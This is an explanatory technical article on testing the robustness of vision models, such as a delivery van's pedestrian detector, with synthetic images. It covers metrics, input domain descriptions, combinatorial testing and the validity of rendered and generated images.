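# Testing the robustness of vision models with synthetic images that vary in meaning

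## What a synthetic robustness test is meant to show

A vision model is a neural network that identifies what an image shows. Carmakers build such models into automated driving systems, and hospitals try them on medical scans. Users want a model to be robust, meaning that it keeps working at dusk, in fog or with the camera at a different height. Testing this with photographs is slow, because testers have to wait for fog and then find pedestrians to photograph in it.

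In a synthetic robustness test, engineers make the images they need instead of waiting for them to turn up. They write down the conditions the vision model must handle (the input domain model) and produce images that show those conditions. They then run the trained model, called the model under test, on the images and compare its outputs with the known right answers. The model's weights, the numbers inside the network, stay fixed throughout. A good result is meant to show that the model will be robust in use, but that conclusion depends on many assumptions.

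### What the model outputs and how people score it

A classification model scores each class on a fixed list for the whole image and predicts the class with the highest score. A detection model outputs a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. A detector therefore has to locate objects as well as classify them, and Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, point out that a change of conditions can hurt the two abilities differently. For this reason, methods that make classifiers more robust often work poorly on detectors.

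Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly. It doesn't suit object detection well, because an image may contain any number of objects. For detectors, testers use recall, the share of the objects present that the model detects. Recall ignores false alarms, so a detector that draws boxes everywhere would score well. Testers therefore usually report precision too, which is the share of detections that are correct.

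Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region fits the true one:

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels, the model marks 900 pixels as pedestrian, and 800 of those are right. The union is 1,000 + 900 − 800 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. In detection, a box commonly counts as correct only if its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. In segmentation, testers usually pool the pixels of each class over the test set, compute one IoU per class, and average over the classes to get the mean IoU, or mIoU. Because the pixels are pooled, one nearby pedestrian of 20,000 pixels counts as much as a hundred distant ones of 200 pixels each, so a model can miss most of the distant ones with little effect on its score.

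### What a fixed test set leaves out

Suppose the makers of a pedestrian detector for a city delivery van's emergency brake test it on real photographs with 10,000 labelled pedestrians. The detector finds 9,500 of them, a recall of 95%. Only 40 of the pedestrians wear dark clothing at night, and the detector finds 20 of these. If it had missed all 40, overall recall would have fallen only to 94.8%, a change that is easy to overlook. These 40 form a subgroup, meaning all inputs that share a stated combination of values, here dark clothing and night. Measuring recall on the subgroup separately would also reveal little, because with 40 cases a standard 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 35% to 65%.

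Some situations are rare in real test sets because they are rare in the world. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of wheelchair users, who are rarer than walking pedestrians on the street and therefore in the data. They argue that average metrics can miss a model's weaknesses, especially when the test set consists mostly of common cases, even though a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one.

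The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical pedestrian model with an IoU of 80% that does consistently badly on dark-skinned pedestrians. The post also reports a real experiment, in which the institute's researchers trained a segmentation network on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, then moved a single pedestrian around one scene and recorded the IoU at each position. As expected, the network did better when the pedestrian was near. But the pattern was not symmetric, so something besides distance was affecting the result. This would have been very hard to detect with a test set of unrelated street photographs.

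### Making images to order

The generator is the system that turns a description into an image. A 3D renderer computes the image from a scene file that lists shapes, surface materials, light sources and a camera position. A driving simulator adds traffic, weather and moving people. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images by training on photographs. One of its two networks turns random numbers into images, while the other learns to tell those images from real ones. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps to produce an image, and a text prompt can guide those steps.

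Vision-language models relate images to text and can answer questions about a picture, which makes them useful for checking and sorting generated images. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to edit one feature of a real image, then a vision-language model to look for features shared by the images on which the tested model fails.

The main attraction for a tester is control. If engineers change only the fog, they can attribute a drop in performance to it. A renderer also provides labels with almost no extra work, because its scene data already includes the position of every object. With a GAN or a diffusion model, the label is only what somebody requested, and the picture may not match it. Synthetic images also make rare conditions easy to produce, so the van's makers could have 4,000 pedestrians in dark clothing at night instead of 40. Hofmeijer and colleagues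 nonetheless find that researchers have explored synthetic data far less for validation than for training.

No source of images is best in every respect. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, compares the options. Collected photographs are realistic, but they take a lot of work to gather, and it is hard to find ones that differ in only one respect. Artificial corruptions such as blur are easy to apply and adjust, but they don't reproduce many outdoor conditions. Renderers allow precise control, but they need a 3D model for every class of object, and traditional renderers handle snow poorly. Text-driven diffusion models scale well and produce realistic images, and the benchmark adds a way to increase a condition gradually, from light snowfall to an object buried in snow.

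### Changes of meaning and changes of pixels

A semantic variation is a change in what an image shows that a person can name, such as fog, a different viewpoint, or a black coat in place of a yellow one. Each nameable factor, with its possible values, is a semantic dimension. Pixel noise, by contrast, randomly shifts the brightness of individual pixels, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, without changing the scene.

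An adversarial pixel change is also small, but an attacker chooses it to make the model fail. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the usual formulation. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the model's loss L(x + δ, y), a measure of its error, while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. When ε is small, a person sees no difference, but the model may still give a wrong answer.

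Semantic variations mostly fall outside that budget. The black coat alters thousands of pixel values by a large amount, so a guarantee for all changes smaller than ε does not cover it. Mozumder and colleagues therefore start from a definition without any pixel distance. A model N is robust to a set of semantic features F if

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every image x and every feature f in F,

where Δ changes the image with respect to that feature. They then restrict F to features that should make no difference to the requirement under test. One of their requirements says that a car must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. The other vehicle's colour should have no bearing on that, whereas its distance should. The equation is strict, since a single changed output breaks it. Engineers often ask for something weaker, stability: performance should change by no more than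 a stated amount as conditions vary.

### Does resistance to pixel attacks help?

Engineers can harden a model against pixel attacks through adversarial training, in which they alter training images to fool the model and then train it to answer correctly on the altered versions. One might hope that this also helps the model cope with every other kind of change.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, tested classifiers on images made with a GAN. A GAN's generator builds an image layer by layer. Its early layers control coarse features, such as the shape of a building, and its later layers control fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. The researchers changed the values inside chosen layers of a trained generator and searched for the smallest change that made a classifier output a wrong label picked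 in advance. In one case, the classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the altered image gained a darker sky and a fresh eruption. Five human judges voted on whether each image still showed its original class.

The table gives the average size of the change that caused a misclassification, so a larger number means a more robust classifier. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs.

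| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet | Coarse changes (first six layers) | Fine changes (last six layers) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, no pixel-attack training | 85.16% | 97 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, no pixel-attack training | 76.15% | 89 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet50, pixel-attack training (Engstrom) | 57.90% | 33 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, pixel-attack training ("Fast") | 55.45% | 29 | 102 | 35 |

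Among the three ResNet50 models, pixel-attack training made fine texture changes much harder to exploit and coarse changes much easier. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely on texture, while those trained against pixel attacks learn to ignore it and rely instead on coarse cues, which are also fragile. That seems plausible, though the experiment does not settle it. The models trained against pixel attacks were also much less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of the gap. When the search could use all layers, the method found a misclassification for over 80% of the starting images with every classifier. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, pixel-attack training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes.

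A later paper, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), finds that training on attacked data can strengthen a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data without being part of it. (In one well-known dataset, water birds mostly appear in front of water.) Such training can also weaken this reliance when the correlation is only moderate or the true cue is easy to pick up. The evidence comes from a theory of linear classifiers and from artificial Gaussian data, so it shows that the harm is not inevitable but not how often real vision models avoid it.

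A pixel-robustness score is a poor substitute for a test on semantic variations, as work on face recognition shows. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked face recognition models by editing features such as age and pose. Defences designed for other threats raised accuracy under this attack by at most 6.0%, while training on the semantic edits raised it by up to 28.6%.

### From a good score to a robust model

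Suppose the van's makers run such a test and the detector does well. To conclude that the detector is robust in use, they need five premises, any one of which can be false even if the other four are true.

1. The description covers what matters. *It might have no entry for people on electric scooters, whom the detector misses.*
2. Each image shows what its description says. *An image meant to show a pedestrian in fog might contain no pedestrian, so that the test counts a correct output as a miss.*
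3. Results transfer to real images. *The detector might be picking out rendered pedestrians by unnaturally clean outlines that no real camera records.*
4. The test measures stability with the right design and the right statistic. *Recall might average 95% over all conditions and stand at 50% for dark clothing at night.*
5. The sampling or search was able to find the bad cases. *The description might include low sun directly behind a pedestrian, the one situation in which the detector fails, while no image in the sample happens to show it.*

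Each of these failures is plausible. Abrecht and colleagues say that nobody can list all the relevant properties of an open road, and Mozumder and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. When they changed the colour of the vehicle ahead in driving images, teal was among the colours that consistently led to failures, but it had not been in their original description. They found it because their method finds features common to the failing images and feeds them back into the next round.

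The second premise concerns image validity, which was a problem for Dunn and colleagues even before they perturbed anything. In a typical run, their judges rejected about 53 of 192 generated images for not showing the intended class. Generators have improved since 2020, but Dünkel and colleagues still needed to filter out images that had drifted out of their class. An image can also show the right thing but contain invisible pixel changes. Shapira and colleagues found that an earlier "semantic" attack on face recognition lost much of its success after JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine pixel detail. Part of the attack's effect had evidently come from such changes rather than the visible edit.

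Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated tests of object detectors reproduced many of the performance trends seen in real tests. They add that such conclusions depend on how faithful and representative the simulation is.

A test's design and choice of statistic can change its conclusion even when every image is valid. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers under 14 kinds of shift and found that the ranking of models changed with the kind of shift and its severity. A buyer who compared two models in light snow might therefore prefer the other one in heavy snow. The choice of statistic matters because the average score, the score on the worst subgroup and the result on the worst single image measure different things.

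Finding a model's weaknesses is hard because conditions interact. According to the Lamarr Institute's post, a weakness seen along one dimension may come from a mixture of location, contrast and occlusion, and a tester who varies one factor at a time can miss that mixture. Ten dimensions with five values each give nearly ten million combinations.

Showing that a detector has a weakness takes far less than showing that it is robust. If the van's detector misses a synthetic pedestrian in dark clothing, the makers can conclude that the real detector has a weakness there as long as the image is valid and the result transfers, even if the description is incomplete and the search is crude. If the detector misses nobody, they need all five premises to conclude that it is robust in use.

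## Describing the range of inputs the model must handle

The test is based on an input domain model, which lists the semantic dimensions, the values each can take, and the rules for which values may occur together. The first premise in the argument for robustness is that this description covers what matters.

### The product form and its constraints

The simplest input domain model is a product of sets:

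Z = Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn

Each Zi is the set of values of one semantic dimension, and each element of Z takes one value from every set. The number of elements is the product of the sizes of the sets, so it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The makers of the delivery van might choose five dimensions for their pedestrian detector:

| Semantic dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
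| Time of day | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Clothing | dark, light, bright, patterned, reflective | 5 |
| Distance | 5–10 m, 10–20 m, 20–40 m, 40–80 m | 4 |
| Occlusion (how much of the person is out of sight behind something) | none, partial, heavy | 3 |

This gives 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations, each of which is a subgroup of the narrowest kind this description can express. A broader subgroup leaves some dimensions open. For example, "dark clothing at night" covers 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 of the 720.

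Constraints then remove combinations that cannot occur. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues use ten dimensions to describe a person crossing at a junction, which gives 11,520 combinations. As an illustration, they add the rule that a wet or icy road always shows reflections. The rule forbids only two pairs of values (wet without reflections and icy without reflections), but it removes 2,304 combinations, leaving 9,216.

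Engineers also use constraints to exclude inputs that are possible but out of scope. Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, tested a system that spots other aircraft from a light plane. They limited the domain to altitudes of 200 to 2,000 metres and to daylight without rain, based on the system's requirements. Excluding possible inputs needs more care than excluding impossible ones, because they can still occur. If the van's makers left out pedestrians beyond 40 metres in fog, they would remove 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 combinations, but something else would then have to protect those pedestrians, such as a limiter that slows the van in fog. The van has no such limiter, so its makers keep all 720 combinations.

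### Trees of features

A product assigns every input a value on every dimension. This gets awkward when a feature has details of its own, since "type of wheelchair" makes no sense for somebody on foot. In a tree, general features sit near the root and details branch off only where they apply. The van's makers could write:

- Road user = exactly one of (walker, wheelchair user, scooter rider, _)
- Wheelchair user = exactly one of (manual chair, powered chair)
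- Carried items = any of (umbrella, suitcase, pushchair, _)

Under "exactly one of", the numbers of options are added, so the road user has 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 options. Under "any of", each item may be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Adding both branches to the van's description would multiply its 720 combinations by 4 × 8 = 32, to 23,040.

The underscore is a placeholder for values the author did not foresee. It does not add to the count, because nobody can cover an unnamed value. It marks the list as unfinished, for both people and software, so that a later search may extend it. Mozumder and colleagues use this kind of tree in SeFaR, but their operator allows at most one option rather than exactly one.

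### Where the dimensions come from

Engineers often start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is specified to work. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French government paper, quotes the driving-automation standard J3016, whose definition of an ODD includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, as well as road features that must be present or absent. The ODD came up in every interview for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023).

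An ODD still needs to be translated into things a camera can see. The list in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* includes communication modes, which are not visible in an image. A grey coat in front of a grey wall may cause a detector to fail without appearing in any ODD. Published lists can also be unclear about what they describe. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) argues that the taxonomy in the standard ISO 34503 classifies the surroundings a vehicle may meet, not the conditions it is designed for. The van's makers need to know both, because the surroundings determine who might step in front of the van and the design conditions determine which of those cases they have promised to handle.

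Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each property of a system. For a street's lighting, "more" suggests glare and "none" a failed lamp. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger adapted the method to computer vision as CV-HAZOP, which they recommend for designing test data and evaluating existing datasets. The resulting checklist has over 1,000 entries, according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

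Experts supply dimensions from their knowledge of the field. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) described pedestrians by features such as age, gender, clothing colour and occlusion, drawing on earlier work on automotive ODDs. They argue that developers can tell which data to collect when a weakness lies along a named dimension, but may not be able to when failures form an unnamed cluster. Dimensions can also come from past failures. For example, if the van missed somebody under an umbrella during last winter's trials, the description should include umbrellas.

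### From categories to scene settings

A *validation parameter space* lists all the scene and sensor settings that a test will vary, each with a name, a range and a sampling rule. It replaces words like "dusk" with values a renderer can use, such as the sun's angle. For a 3D renderer, most of these settings are already in the scene file. For example, a test might vary a particular pedestrian's sideways position from 1.5 to 5.5 metres in steps of 1 metre, which makes five positions.

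The images vary on three levels. A scene generator builds a street and places buildings, trees and people in it by random rules, checking that no two objects overlap. Within that street, software then changes individual settings, such as the way a person faces or the height of the sun. Finally, a camera simulation adds noise, blur or a wrong exposure to the image. Engineers can run through a full grid of settings or draw them at random. A full grid soon becomes impractical because six settings with ten values each make a million images, which would take one machine 19 years at ten minutes per image. Engineers can save time by starting with coarse steps and refining them only where the detector goes from passing to failing.

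Random draws cluster in some places and leave others empty. Murschitz and colleagues therefore used low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads the points so that no large region stays untested. A solver, a program for reasoning about logical rules, checked every point against the domain description. If repeated draws broke the rules, the solver constructed a valid case. If it could not, the description was contradictory.

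### Testing every pair of values

Rendering all 720 combinations is feasible, but each needs many images with different people and streets, and every new dimension multiplies the total. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of combinations to test. A set of tests has t-wise coverage if, for every choice of t dimensions, each allowed combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Pairwise testing is the case where t = 2.

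The van's description contains 143 pairs of values, and each test covers ten of them. Pairwise coverage takes at least 20 tests, because clothing and distance form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each test can include only one of these. Here, 20 tests are also enough. In the table below, each cell is one test and lists its weather, time of day and occlusion.

| Clothing | 5–10 m | 10–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–80 m |
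|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | clear, day, none | rain, dusk, partial | fog, night, heavy | snow, day, none |
| Light | rain, night, partial | clear, day, heavy | snow, day, partial | fog, dusk, none |
| Bright | fog, night, partial | snow, night, none | clear, dusk, none | rain, day, heavy |
| Patterned | snow, dusk, heavy | fog, day, partial | rain, dusk, none | clear, night, partial |
| Reflective | snow, night, none | fog, dusk, heavy | rain, day, partial | clear, night, none |

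Picking tests at random is less efficient than pairwise selection. For the junction with 9,216 combinations, Gladisch and colleagues used a tool to generate a pairwise set of 21 tests. When they drew 21 tests at random instead, they missed about 28 of the 321 possible pairs on average. They still missed about three pairs with 50 random tests, and usually covered all 321 only with 100.

Pairwise testing can miss any failure that requires three values at once. The van's description has 533 triples of values, and 20 tests with ten triples each can include at most 200. Only one test in the table combines dark clothing with night, and it places the person 20 to 40 metres away, in fog and mostly hidden. A detector that misses everyone in dark clothing at night beyond 40 metres could therefore pass all 20 tests. If a detector fails that one test, its makers cannot tell whether the darkness, the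 fog or the occlusion caused the failure.

Covering every triple would take at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests. For the junction, the number of tests rises from 21 for pairs to 73 for triples, 210 for groups of four, and 4,393 for groups of eight.

The case for testing only combinations of a few factors comes from ordinary software. *Combinatorial testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, cites evidence from several fields that one or two factors trigger most failures, that progressively fewer failures need three or more, and that none needed more than six. Even for software, NIST warns that testing all pairs of factors is not enough.

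It is unclear how far this rule applies to neural networks. A software fault often depends on an explicit condition, such as low pressure together with high volume. A vision model has no such branches, so several weak influences may add up to a failure. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that handled each of several changes to a minivan separately but mistook 300 of 1,000 images for snowploughs when all the changes were combined. Combinatorial tests do find real faults in driving systems, though. Tests with the tool *ComOpT* (2021) found situations in which the Apollo driving software hit crossing pedestrians or failed to make a simple right turn.

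Engineers can also use coverage to look for gaps in existing photographs. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this requires a label on every image for every condition, which few datasets have. For Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, Gladisch and colleagues instead recorded which of 34 labelled classes each image contained. The training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%, partly because no validation image showed a tunnel. Automatic labelling is another option, but Gannamaneni and colleagues report that it works less well for pedestrians in poor light or behind obstacles, which are often the cases testers most want to find.

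One image per pair is a very weak requirement, since a detector can get a single image right by luck. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) attaches a weight to each value, so that more important combinations need more images to count as covered.

### Possible conditions and probable ones

A list of combinations shows which conditions can occur but not how often they do. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how frequency affects measured accuracy, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on photographs of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on photographs of 100 cats and 900 dogs. If the photographs follow the ratio in Germany, which Wiesbrock puts at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

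Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial testing because it picks cases without regard to their frequency. In the van's table, seven of the 20 tests take place at night and five in fog, regardless of how often the van works in those conditions, so average recall over those tests would be a poor estimate of recall in service. But Gladisch and colleagues say they care about each individual test, and for finding weaknesses a rare combination is as useful as a common one. The objection does apply to anyone who averages the 20 results and presents the figure as the detector's recall on the street.

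To get a meaningful average, Wiesbrock attaches a probability to every combination. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and 1/3 of dogs are black, a black dog has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. The second figure has to be the share among dogs, and such conditional figures are hard to collect for every combination. Suppose 10% of the van's encounters happen at night and 5% of pedestrians wear reflective clothing. If the two were independent, 0.5% of encounters would involve reflective clothing at night. But road workers and joggers wear reflective vests because it is dark, so the true figure could be 2%. A full table for the van would need 719 numbers. Wiesbrock asks experts only for the frequencies within each dimension and a formula for each dependence, and an algorithm computes the rest.

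It helps to store the probabilities separately from the set of conditions. If the van's makers start selling it in northern Norway, snow becomes much more common, but only the probabilities change, not the 720 combinations or the results on them. A low probability is no reason to delete a combination. The University of York's list includes toll booths and police traffic stops as rare elements that are still in scope.

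### Factors that should change the answer

A pedestrian's coat should not affect the detector's output, but her distance and visibility should. If she walks from 10 metres away to 40, the correct box shrinks, and if a lorry hides her completely, the correct output is no box. The van's makers therefore need to record, for each dimension, whether and how the correct output changes as that dimension varies. Otherwise they may mistake a correct response for instability.

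Mozumder and colleagues vary only features that are irrelevant to the requirement under test. In their example, the requirement is not to pass a stopped school bus. Editing the bus into an ordinary car makes the rule inapplicable, so a model that then passes the car has made no mistake. The same edit would be fair in a test of whether the model keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. They found no automatic way to decide whether an edit is fair and leave that judgment to domain experts.

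Distance also makes the task harder, in addition to changing the box. Some loss of recall at 80 metres is reasonable, and how much the makers can accept depends on the van's brakes. At 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the van needs about 14 metres to stop once the brakes act. The model therefore has time for another chance to detect somebody it misses at 80 metres, but not at 15 metres.

### Where the description fits badly

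The description divides distance, which is continuous, into four bands, and their boundaries should be based on how large objects appear in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 1,700 ÷ d pixels high at a distance of d metres, or 170 pixels at 10 metres, 85 at 20 and 21 at 80. The person's height in the image halves across each of the van's bands, although the first band is 5 metres wide and the last is 40.

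The average for a band can still hide a failure. If the detector finds everyone at 22 metres and nobody at 38, a recall of 60% for the 20–40 metre band is wrong for both distances. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each cell, though he concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically. A practical check is to place pedestrians at random distances within a band and see whether the misses cluster at one end. Splitting the 20–40 metre band in two would raise the number of cells from 720 to 900. No division is fine enough to rule out hidden failures, however, because a small change in the input can flip a network's output. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that this brittleness makes it hard to argue from a sample of scenarios to coverage of the whole ODD.

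Some dimensions cannot vary independently. If the van's makers added "height in pixels" alongside distance, most combinations would be impossible, since distance largely determines that height. Gladisch and colleagues can include the contrast between person and background as a dimension of their junction because clothing is not on their list. In the van's description, contrast would depend on clothing, lighting and the wall behind the person, so a tester who sets those three can only measure contrast afterwards. Constraints can remove impossible combinations, but testers still can't separate the effects of two factors that always change together. If snow always comes with an overcast sky, testers cannot tell from valid images which of them caused a miss.

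The hardest factor to handle is one that nobody listed. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list factors relevant to validating autonomous vehicles and add that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Even a complete list would go out of date, as older descriptions of city traffic did when electric scooters appeared. If no list can be complete, it seems that a test based on a list can never support a claim about real streets.

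Adding missing factors to the list later partly solves this problem, and it can take fewer new tests than one might fear. Gladisch and colleagues had a description of roads with 15 dimensions and 1.8 trillion combinations, and 420 tests were enough to cover every pair of values. They then added road friction, with four values. They needed 63 more tests when all the old tests had used normal friction, but usually none when the old tests had assigned friction at random. This suggests, as an easy precaution, letting everything outside the description vary at random instead of holding it fixed. The open placeholder also helps by giving new factors a place in the tree, but no tests cover those factors until somebody fills it in.

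The van's makers can fill gaps in their description by recording encounters during trials and checking which ones it fails to capture. They can also use the recordings to estimate roughly how much is still missing. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. With 30 such kinds in 10,000 encounters, it is about 0.3%. This assumes that future traffic resembles the trials and that somebody notices when a situation is new. The estimate would leave out any unlisted factor that people overlook, such as a pattern of shadows that confuses only the network.

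The claim should then be stated relative to the list. Murschitz and colleagues accept that a closed description may leave out situations that can occur, but answer that the people who write it at least know exactly where the limits of their test data are. The van's makers could then say that recall reached a certain level in each of the 720 combinations, which others can check and dispute. This is weaker than saying that the detector is robust in city traffic, which would need a separate argument that the list leaves out nothing important. The claim also has to name the version of the list. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) proposes tying every ODD description to one version of the language it is written in, because a later version might change what a term such as "heavy rain" means without anyone noticing.

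## Making the images and checking what they show

The van's makers now need images for their 720 combinations. For "dark clothing, night, fog, 20–40 metres, no occlusion", for example, they need images of a person in a street under those conditions, each with the correct box around the person. The second premise in the argument for robustness is that every image matches its description.

### Two requirements for a valid image

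Each test image must match its description and label. If the description specifies dark clothing but the generator draws a yellow raincoat, testers will count the result in the wrong subgroup. When testers compare two images to measure the effect of one factor, the images must differ only in that factor. If adding fog also moves the pedestrian ten metres further away, either change could explain why the model missed the pedestrian.

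Testers can measure recall in fog without the second requirement, but they need it to show that the fog lowered recall.

The second requirement allows changes that necessarily follow from the intended one. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) varied the time of day in a rendered street, which also changed the illumination and contrast, as happens at real dusk. Image pairs made this way can support a claim about time of day, but not one about brightness at constant contrast.

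Four kinds of generator are in common use, and they go wrong in different ways:

| Generator | What the tester controls | Where the label comes from | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D renderer | every setting in the scene file | the scene file | the simulation lacks a physical effect |
| Label map to image | the class of every pixel | the map itself | the picture departs from the map |
| Text prompt | whatever the prompt mentions | the prompt | the generator ignores part of the prompt |
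| Edit by instruction | the feature in the instruction | the original image | other features change too |

### Rendering a 3D scene

Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, rendered 105,500 images of German traffic signs, 500 for each of 211 classes. Their software makes an image in five steps:

1. It takes a clean drawing of a sign, fades the colours by a random amount, and marks patches of dirt and old stickers in grey.
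2. A GAN turns the marked drawing into a realistic worn surface.
3. The software mounts the sign on a pole in a 3D scene, sometimes with other signs on the same pole. It picks a camera angle and one of 327 surroundings that supply the light, and in three-quarters of the images it adds a tree.
4. A renderer computes the image, along with a mask that marks the pixels belonging to the sign.
5. A camera simulation adds exposure errors, lens blur, noise and up to 10 pixels of motion blur.

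The software supplies the class label and the mask, whereas Sielemann and colleagues cite an average of 90 minutes to annotate and check one Cityscapes photograph by hand. The dataset also records the random settings used to make each image, so a tester can sort results by blur or camera angle. The researchers used the same software to make three sets of images with no, medium and strong motion blur. A classifier trained on real signs had a robustness score of 0.90 on the set without blur, 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur.

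A scene file records what is in the scene, which may differ from what is visible in the image. The tree in step 3 darkens the sign only if the sun is behind it, so a tester who wants results for shaded signs cannot just select the images with a tree. The van's makers face the same problem with occlusion, because the scene file still lists a pedestrian who is behind a lorry. They can measure the occlusion automatically by rendering the pedestrian's mask with and without the lorry and comparing the pixel counts. If 3,000 of 10,000 pixels remain visible, the pedestrian is 70% hidden.

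Physical effects missing from the simulation are harder to notice. Real traffic signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light from headlights back towards the car, but the Signset software does not simulate this. A sign lit by headlights at night would therefore look wrong, although its label would be right. The same omission would spoil all the van's images of reflective clothing at night, which make up 48 of its 720 combinations.

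*PUG* (2023) describes a family of datasets that researchers at Meta made with the Unreal Engine, software for building video games. They load 3D objects and backgrounds into the engine, and a short program then sends it the settings for a scene and receives an image about a second later. One dataset, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of its factors:

70 animals × 64 backgrounds × 3 sizes × 4 textures × 4 camera angles = 215,040 images

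The same elephant appears in front of every background, so if a classifier recognises it on a road but not in a museum, the change of background must have caused the failure.

PUG: ImageNet varies more factors, including light intensity and the object's pose, and covers 151 ImageNet classes with 724 objects. Covering every combination of factors would take about nine million images per object. The researchers instead varied one factor at a time, which took 122 images per object but left combinations untested.

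A ResNet50 with 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet photographs labelled only 35.7% of these images correctly when the object's size varied, 27.0% when its texture varied and 13.6% when the light varied. Part of the drop may be due to the images rather than the classifier, because even though the labels are exact, a person might not recognise every object in the dimmest light. Testers would need to measure human accuracy on the same images to separate hard images from impossible ones.

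### Turning a label map into an image

A label map is a grid that assigns each pixel a class, such as road, sky or pedestrian. Engineers train a GAN to turn these maps into images, using pairs of label maps and photographs. Both of the GAN's networks take the map as input. After training, testers can move a pedestrian in the map and generate an image of the new scene. They can also generate an image from a real photograph's label map and compare the vision model's results on the two, to test whether results on synthetic images transfer to real ones.

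The tester controls the layout exactly but has little control over appearance, since the class "pedestrian" doesn't specify clothing. The map also serves as the label, which is correct only if the generated image matches it. Small shapes are particularly likely to come out wrong. For example, a pedestrian 80 metres from the van, who would be 21 pixels high in its camera image, may be generated as a smudge. The test would then count a miss even though the image didn't show a recognisable pedestrian.

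The second step of the Signset software works on the same principle. Its map is the marked drawing, and the network learned from just over 200 real worn signs. Since grey stands for dirt in these drawings, the network cannot produce signs with grey areas, although some German signs have them. It also learned from small patches without information about the type of sign, so it cannot reproduce damage typical of one type. But the clean drawing fixes the sign's shape and symbol, so the network only has to add the wear. Sielemann and colleagues point out that GANs trained to draw whole signs often get the geometry wrong.

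### Generating from a text prompt

Generating images from text prompts requires no 3D models or maps. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field" and passed them to Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Each image's label was the object named in its prompt.

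A label taken from the prompt can be wrong because generative models sometimes ignore parts of a prompt. The PUG researchers chose a game engine partly for this reason. Details the prompt doesn't mention can also change between images. If a tester adds "in heavy snow" and runs the model again, the new image may show a different backpack from a different side, so comparing the two images would not isolate the effect of the snow.

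Dünkel and colleagues found a way to keep most of the image fixed in CNS-Bench. They start both images from the same random noise and change the generator itself:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the weights of the diffusion model, and θ_LoRA stands for a small set of additional weights that the researchers train separately for each class and condition. The number s sets the strength. At s = 0 the model generates the original image, and as s grows it adds more snow. The first denoising steps largely determine the layout of the image, so they leave out the additional weights for the first quarter of the steps, and the object mostly keeps its shape.

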